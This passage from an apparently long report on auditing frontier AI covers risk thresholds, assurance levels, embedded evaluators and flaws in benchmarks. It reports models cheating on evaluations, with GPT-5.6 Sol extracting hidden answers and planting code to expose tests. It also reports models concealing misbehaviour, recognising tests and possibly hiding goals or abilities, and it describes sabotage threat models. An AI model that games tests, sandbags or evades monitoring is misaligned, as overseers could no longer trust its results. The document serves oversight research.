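| A version without safeguards | How much harm the model could assist when the auditor tries hard to draw out its ability | Whether the model has further ability that the auditor's methods did not reach |
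| Internals and training data | Whether further training brings out more ability, and whether there are signs that the model is holding back | What the company does with its other models |
| Staff and records | Who is exempt from the safeguards, what has gone wrong before, and what other models exist | What staff conceal and the records omit |

An auditor with access only to the public interface can prove danger much more easily than safety. A single dangerous answer shows that the safeguards can fail, but the auditor might find none in a month of testing only because they were less inventive than a future attacker would be.

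Testing a version of the model without safeguards can make the audit much simpler. If skilled testers give that version good tools and it still offers nothing beyond an ordinary textbook, the auditor hardly needs to examine the safeguards. If it is dangerous, the case for safety rests entirely on the safeguards, so the auditor has to examine them closely. METR also received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can help show whether a poor result came from lack of ability or lack of effort.

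Talking to a developer's staff can change how an auditor interprets a published result. Anthropic had reported a high score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments in Anthropic's report.

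### What "safe enough" could mean

To decide whether a model passes, the auditor needs both an estimate of its risk and a limit to compare it with. There are at least three ways to set that limit. A fixed limit caps the risk regardless of what other companies do or how useful the model is. A limit on added risk counts only the risk the model adds to some baseline. The third approach accepts a risk if the benefits are larger.

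These approaches lead to different verdicts on the same evidence when applied to Larkfield. The table assumes that an attack would cause $50 billion in harm and that the model brings $2 billion a year in benefits. One row also assumes that a rival's unfiltered model is available and gives each attempt a 5 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

| Standard | Limit | Larkfield's central estimate | Verdict |
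|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on assisted attacks | 0.1% a year | 1.2% a year | Fail |
| Added risk, compared with a world without AI | 0.5% a year | 1% a year | Fail |
| Added risk, compared with the rival's model | 0.5% a year | 0.2% a year | Pass |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Expected harm below $2 billion a year | $500 million a year | Pass |

A developer cannot meet a fixed limit by showing that another developer is worse, but somebody has to choose the number. Developers mostly describe risk in words instead. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that the risk from its models automating research was "very low", and that this would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. It called this the "absolute" risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the claim. But people who agree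 that a risk is very low may have different probabilities in mind, such as 1% and one in a million.

Judging a model by the risk it adds is easier to defend when dangerous help is already easy to find, since blocking one source would then achieve little. But the result depends mostly on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each can truthfully report adding little risk while the total keeps rising. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the baseline for its High biological threshold at 2021, although the comparison becomes more artificial over time.

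The argument for weighing a model's benefits against its risks is that withholding a useful model also harms people, such as patients who would have had a new drug sooner. Anthropic's framework already lets the company appeal to benefits in some cases, and its February report has a section on them. A bill before the US Congress would make this comparison a legal standard.

### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks

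Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

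An auditor would need at least five estimates to apply this definition to Larkfield: how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how likely the benefits are, how large they would be, and how to compare lives with money or medical progress. The definition also does not specify the period over which to count harms and benefits. Larkfield's benefits might arrive every year from release, while most of the danger might come in a single year when someone finds a reliable way around the filter.

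If the auditor reads the definition as a comparison of expected values, Larkfield passes because its expected harm of $500 million is less than its $2 billion of benefits. It could pass even with a 4% yearly chance of a $50 billion attack. If Larkfield added a popular accounting feature that doubled the benefits to $4 billion, the permitted chance would rise to 8%, even though the biological danger would be the same. The people at risk from the attack may never use the accounting feature.

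The definition also requires only that benefits exceed risks, even if the developer could reduce the risks further at little cost. Suppose Larkfield's model already passes, and a better filter would cost $1 million and prevent $300 million of expected harm. Almost any sensible regulator would want Larkfield to buy the filter, but the definition would not require it. Requiring companies to also adopt safeguards whose benefits exceed their costs would close this gap.

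The bill also considers added risk, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). Larkfield could therefore discount information available in a library, but apparently not information available from the rival's model. A separate phrase about assistance "that is not publicly available" gives lawyers some room to argue that point. The bill has no matching rule for benefits, so Larkfield might count the full value of its accounting feature even if ten competitors sell the same thing.

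The definition uses the word "ensure" but does not specify how sure the auditor must be, and Larkfield's result depends on that. With anywhere from 2 to 200 attempts, the expected harm runs from about $50 million to nearly $5 billion a year, a range that includes the $2 billion of benefits. Larkfield passes on the central estimate and fails on the cautious one. Regulations or the bodies' own methods would have to set the required level of confidence.

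### Passing one audit and failing the other

Larkfield's insurer has no interest in the accounting feature and sets a fixed limit of 0.1% a year. The model exceeds that limit even at the low end of the auditor's range. The company kept all three of its promises, but none specified how often the filter must work. A filter that misses one determined attacker in ten is too weak for a model this capable.

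The reverse happens a few months later, when Larkfield releases a small translation model. It scores 9 on the company's test. The directors agree to the release by telephone and sign the form two days after launch, which breaks the promise of prior written approval. The procedural auditor reports a material deviation. The substantive auditor tests a version without safeguards, gives it tools and repeated attempts, and finds that it offers attackers no more help than a textbook would. The release was safe by the insurer's standard. The deviation still belongs in the report, because the board may also sign late when a model is dangerous.

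### How sure is the auditor?

The verdict on Larkfield would deserve more confidence if the auditor had spent two years inside the company rather than two weeks with a test account. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

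| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a little internal information | There are no glaring problems in that system | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, and the company did not pick only flattering results | Those areas are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
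| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly millions of dollars a year | All models, and the right to examine any system, process or decision | The findings are very likely true of the company as a whole | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly millions of dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is not concealing anything important | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

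At AAL-1, an auditor would probably miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, but could miss a secret training run. AAL-3 would catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is meant for when the auditor must assume that a rich and determined company will cheat. It might be used as part of an agreement between the United States and China.

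In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, though a later passage calls only AAL-4 "infeasible" and AAL-3 at least "very difficult". They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

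The levels measure how confident an auditor is, but they don't specify which limit to use. For AAL-2, the paper's example conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. For AAL-3, the example is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An auditor could be very confident of either conclusion without knowing whether the model was safe enough to release.

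### Tests before release

Government institutes and private evaluators have tested models before release for several years. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK institutes and with the private testers METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It described their work as an extra layer of validation and said it included their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings were relevant.

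The best evidence that government tests are useful is that developers have fixed problems the institutes found. Finding these problems does not require an agreed limit, because everyone can recognise a broken safeguard. But fixing them does not establish that the repaired model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. This describes most testers' work well. Someone else, usually the company, then decides what the evidence means for release.

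The company may also decide what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before it was published. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. Readers can therefore trust what is in the post but may wonder what was left out.

### Reviews of a developer's own argument

METR has gone further beyond testing than any other outsider in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In the 2026 reviews, METR picked out the main claims in a report and graded each one on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

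An auditor can agree with a developer's conclusion but doubt part of the argument for it. In its 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking harmful actions of its own that led to catastrophe. It considered eight ways this might happen, such as the model planting weaknesses in code or poisoning its successors' training data. METR read the five redacted passages, asked more than two dozen questions and agreed with the overall conclusion. But it was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, and knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

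METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it doesn't exist before release. An auditor who must approve a launch would have to judge from the remaining, weaker evidence.

METR found Anthropic's argument in the section on automated research inadequate. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR pointed out, someone who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.

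Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR worried that these conversations could push people towards reassuring answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

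METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. A company's conclusion about its model can be correct even when its evidence is inadequate, so a substantive auditor should report on both. If METR had reported only that it agreed, Anthropic would have had little reason to improve the survey.

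The review's timing and terms were weaker than its analysis. METR received the non-public material on 6 March, finished in late April and published in May, long after the model's release. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication, which it did not use. METR described the process as a pilot and wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

An auditor who reviews a company's safety argument starts from questions the company chose. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An independent assessment takes more work, but it lets the auditor investigate dangers that no company has written about.

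### Who has checked the biological claims?

Anthropic's finding about the chemical and biological threshold, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, covers only what the model can do. To conclude that the release is safe enough, a reader also has to believe that the tests drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work and run everywhere, and that the remaining risk is below some acceptable limit. An outside biological test would check the capability finding, but the reader would still have to rely on the company for the rest.

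METR's reviews offer little help with this argument. METR did not examine the chemical and biological sections of the February report and acknowledged that it lacked the relevant expertise. It published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, but an evaluator without biological expertise is poorly placed to confirm a biological threshold.

SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biosecurity, is better placed. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, so the review cannot confirm a finding about a model from September. A favourable review would make Anthropic's general method more credible, but readers would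 still have to assume that the company applied it equally well to the newer model.

A capability finding can also be inconclusive. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. The case for release then depended on those protections, and an auditor who only confirmed that the capability tests were inconclusive would not have shown that the protections worked. The auditor would also have had to attack the filters and check where they ran, and the contractor lapse is a reason to do both.

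### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and investigate problems that never appear in a finished product. The companies' chief executives also promised that the evaluators would be independent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon spoke of "editorial independence".

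However, two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Confidentiality is a real difficulty, because the training details that a company most wants to protect may be the ones that explain a model's behaviour.

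Anthropic has settled on three tiers of rights for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it has the most relevant expertise on biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

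OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims about whether its models might covertly work against their developers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will be able to examine training data, unreleased models and flagged behaviour, which are much more useful for this task than a finished model behind a public interface.

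OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee described a failed safeguard, Apollo could look for other evidence of the failure, but the employee's account alone might never be published.

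thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The criticism seems fair. OpenAI gives each evaluator what a particular assessment needs, whereas an employee can come across a problem that nobody set out to assess. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the original promise.

An auditor's financial ties to the developer are a further concern. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Faculty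 does excellent work, if it judges a model safe enough by a standard it helped to choose, outsiders will reasonably ask whether Accenture's business with Anthropic influenced the verdict.

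## Are today's tests reliable enough to audit against?

Today's tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails, but they can rarely show that a model is safe. Before an auditor bases a pass or fail on a test, its questions and marking have to be correct, and the questions have to measure the ability that matters. The testers must also draw out the model's full ability and run enough trials to distinguish a reliable safeguard from one that worked by chance. Even then, someone has to justify the link between a score and real-world harm.

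The best evidence about faulty questions comes from coding and mathematics, where researchers have recently rechecked several well-known tests. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its safety framework, so errors in coding tests can affect its safety decisions. A developer's private biological test may contain just as many errors, but outsiders usually cannot check it.

### Faulty questions and faulty marking

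SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model sees a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes all of a set of hidden, automated tests. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove the errors in an older one, and had three experts review each of 1,699 problems before it chose the 500.

The experts still missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 59.4% of the 138, flaws in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In one problem, the hidden tests required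 a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so correct fixes that used another name failed.

OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for o3, so 59.4% overstates the error rate for the full set of 500. But the roughly 82 faulty problems it found are alone about 16% of the set, so a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

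Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes. Because faulty marking also lowers scores, an auditor can't correct a result simply by adding a few points.

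OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286, and this second review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so more may be broken.

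The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the top score must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because some hidden tests accept an incomplete fix. A model could also pass a broken task by copying its solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

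Tests written by experts can also contain many errors. Professional mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these were 42% of the original 350 problems, more than eight times the first estimate.

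Wrong questions are probably the easiest of a test's defects to repair, now that AI tools can search for them cheaply. Until someone does so, they can make a safety threshold meaningless. Suppose Larkfield adds a test of hacking skill with 50 break-in exercises, and promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 80% of them, which is 40. In 12 of the exercises, the marking program rejects every correct solution. The highest possible score is then

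(50 − 12) / 50 = 38 / 50 = 76%.

No model can reach the threshold, so Larkfield will never have to add the safeguards, however good its models become at hacking. A model that completes 34 of the 38 sound exercises scores 68% on the full test and looks comfortably safe, even though it completed 89% of the sound ones. An auditor who reruns the test will also get 68% and confirm that Larkfield kept its promise.

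An 80% threshold is unreachable if more than 20% of the exercises reject correct answers. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath both had error rates above 20%, although not every error made a question impossible.

### Measuring the wrong ability

A test can be marked perfectly and still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than what its users think it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and tests of alignment often targeted loosely defined ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one test in ten used complete real-world tasks.

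Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger ones. Their review covered articles from academic conferences up to 2024. Developers may take more care over the tests behind their safety thresholds, but outsiders would need to see those tests to know.

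An auditor can check construct validity by comparing results across tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Suppose Larkfield's auditor gives ten models the company's written biology test, a test of troubleshooting failed experiments, and a general knowledge quiz. If the biology scores follow the quiz scores more closely than the troubleshooting scores, the company's test mostly measures general knowledge, which a would-be attacker could get from an encyclopedia.

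### Models that recognise tests

When an auditor tests how a model will behave, as opposed to what it can do, the model may behave differently because it detects the test. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on what testers can validly conclude, treats this as a problem of ecological validity, or whether test conditions resemble real use.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own) before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results.

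*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts that the researchers also altered the models' reasoning directly. Covert behaviour increased when they suppressed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. At least some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model believing it was being tested. It is less clear how much of the thirtyfold fall this explains.

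*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) confirms that newer models can often detect when they are being tested. The benchmark also estimates how recognisable each test is, so an auditor could give less weight to the easily recognised ones.

However, recognizing a test does not always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes simulated robots, examined models' visible reasoning in hazardous tasks. It found suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes where the model replied once and in 6% of those where it controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the episodes with suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most blatantly dangerous instructions may both look like tests and be easy to refuse.

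The researchers found that awareness of being tested had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model considered that a test might call for a refusal, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises similarly mixed evidence from the literature. Several studies link awareness to safer behaviour, but one found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

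Auditors also can't rely on a model to write down its suspicions. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who was supposedly asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person was presented as an AI lab employee, though the effects were small on average. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new problems.

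This makes a good result hard to interpret. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it learned of incidents in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested the company would probably notice something worse. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thought a test before release could not settle whether such models were behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

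### One model, three measurements

METR's attempt to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do went no better. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A longer horizon means the model can do more work unaided, which matters for thresholds on automating AI research.

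The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its early submissions that exposed the hidden tests. The test result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
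|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and the widest interval extends to more than five years. Each scoring rule has some merit. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions but also removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

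Test results also depend on elicitation, including the instructions and resources that testers give a model. METR suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon. On FrontierMath, Epoch stops a model after a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and forces it to answer once it has used 660,000. Scores under those limits are a reasonable way to compare models, but an attacker or a company with a larger budget has no reason to observe the limits and might get better results.

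METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is sensible, but the independent measurement contributed little to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold, but METR's conclusion does not confirm this.

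### How many clean trials are enough?

Safeguard tests involve another sort of uncertainty, because an auditor can try only a small share of the requests that attackers might make. Suppose Larkfield's auditor sends its filter 30 different dangerous requests and it blocks them all. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

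(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

So a filter that misses nearly one request in ten still has a 5% chance of looking perfect. If the auditor sends 300 requests and the filter blocks every one, the limit falls to

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If a test produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. An auditor who wanted to show a failure rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

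A limit of 1% per request can still leave a high overall risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Larkfield's staff review accounts that trigger the filter more than three times, so the outcome would depend on how quickly they act and how easily the attacker can open another account, neither of which a test of the filter alone measures.

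The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 results might provide little more information than ten independent trials, and the upper limit after ten clean trials is 26%. The limit also doesn't cover a new jailbreak, which could defeat the filter every time.

Only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

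### From a test score to a real attack

Even a precise score on a well-made biology test does not measure how much the model would help an actual attacker. Models already outscore experts on some written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this performance translates into success in the laboratory.

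The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but were given no protocols or help. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

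On the main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with only nine successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

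Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory has at least two plausible explanations. Written tests may exaggerate what novices can get from a model, since experts write the questions and a novice may not notice a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may also have used the models badly, as four in ten never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues could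 not separate the two explanations, and they caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's results were also out of date when published. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months later. Most of the models used in the trial came out in the first half of 2025, and participants had access to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days. By the time the paper was published, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

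An auditor assessing Larkfield's model could still use the trial to check assumptions. The risk estimate for Larkfield assumed that AI makes an attacker six times as likely to succeed, well above 2.6, the top of the pooled interval. The gap would be a good reason to question the assumption for a model from mid-2025, but it's a much weaker reason for a newer model. A new trial would take longer than most companies would delay a release.

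### What technical standards supply

In older industries, an auditor can often look up a limit in a technical standard. For frontier AI, existing standards mostly describe how an organisation should manage risk and let it set its own limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international standards, including ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

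Under these standards, an organisation should justify the criteria by which it judges risks and connect its test results to how likely and severe a harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues found the standards strong on structure but often abstract. Committees wrote the AI standards before general-purpose models became widespread, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. By contrast, developers' frameworks contain specific capability thresholds and rules for when to test, but often leave out why the company chose a threshold or what a given score implies about the chance of harm.

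An auditor could therefore apply ISO 31000 to Larkfield and report that the company never justified raising its biological threshold from 60 to 70. That would be a substantive finding, and it would hold regardless of the test's quality. But the auditor could not use the standard to determine whether 60 was the right threshold or how often a filter should be allowed to fail.

Ziosi and colleagues described this gap in standards in October 2025. It remained in September 2026, when Krywko reported that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. An auditor who needs a numerical limit must still take one from another source, such as an insurer or a government, and defend the choice.

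### Conclusions that survive

Most of these defects do not undermine proof that a model has a dangerous ability. If Larkfield's model completes one realistic break-in from start to finish, the 12 faulty exercises elsewhere in the test and the number of trials make little difference. The auditor should still read the full record of the attempt, in case the marking program accepted a wrong answer or the model found a copy of the solution instead of working it out.

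A test can still give auditors useful evidence when the model cheats on it. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code, METR learned little about whether the model could do the assigned programming, but it did learn that the model would break the rules of a task and could find material the testers had tried to hide. An auditor interested in hacking or loss of control would want to know both.

Comparisons between models also hold up fairly well, because both models answer the same faulty questions. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Developers already make such comparisons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable one. Such a finding is only as reassuring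 as the evidence about the stronger model, and it can be wrong if one model saw the answers in training or is better at hiding its ability.

An audit can tolerate a good deal of error in a test when the model scores far below the threshold. Larkfield's translation model scored 9 on the biological test, against a threshold of 70. If faulty questions were the only problem, about 87% of the test would have to be faulty to lower a true score of 70 to 9. The auditor's own attempts at elicitation also produced nothing beyond textbook help. Several weak pieces of evidence that agree can justify passing a model like that, but not one that scored 68, where a few bad questions or a better prompt would change the result.

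Any of these findings can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the translation model, the report might specify which tools the auditor used and how many attempts it made. If someone later released software that let small models do much more, Larkfield could no longer cite the old result, even though neither the model nor the test had changed.

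## How have the two kinds of audit worked in other industries?

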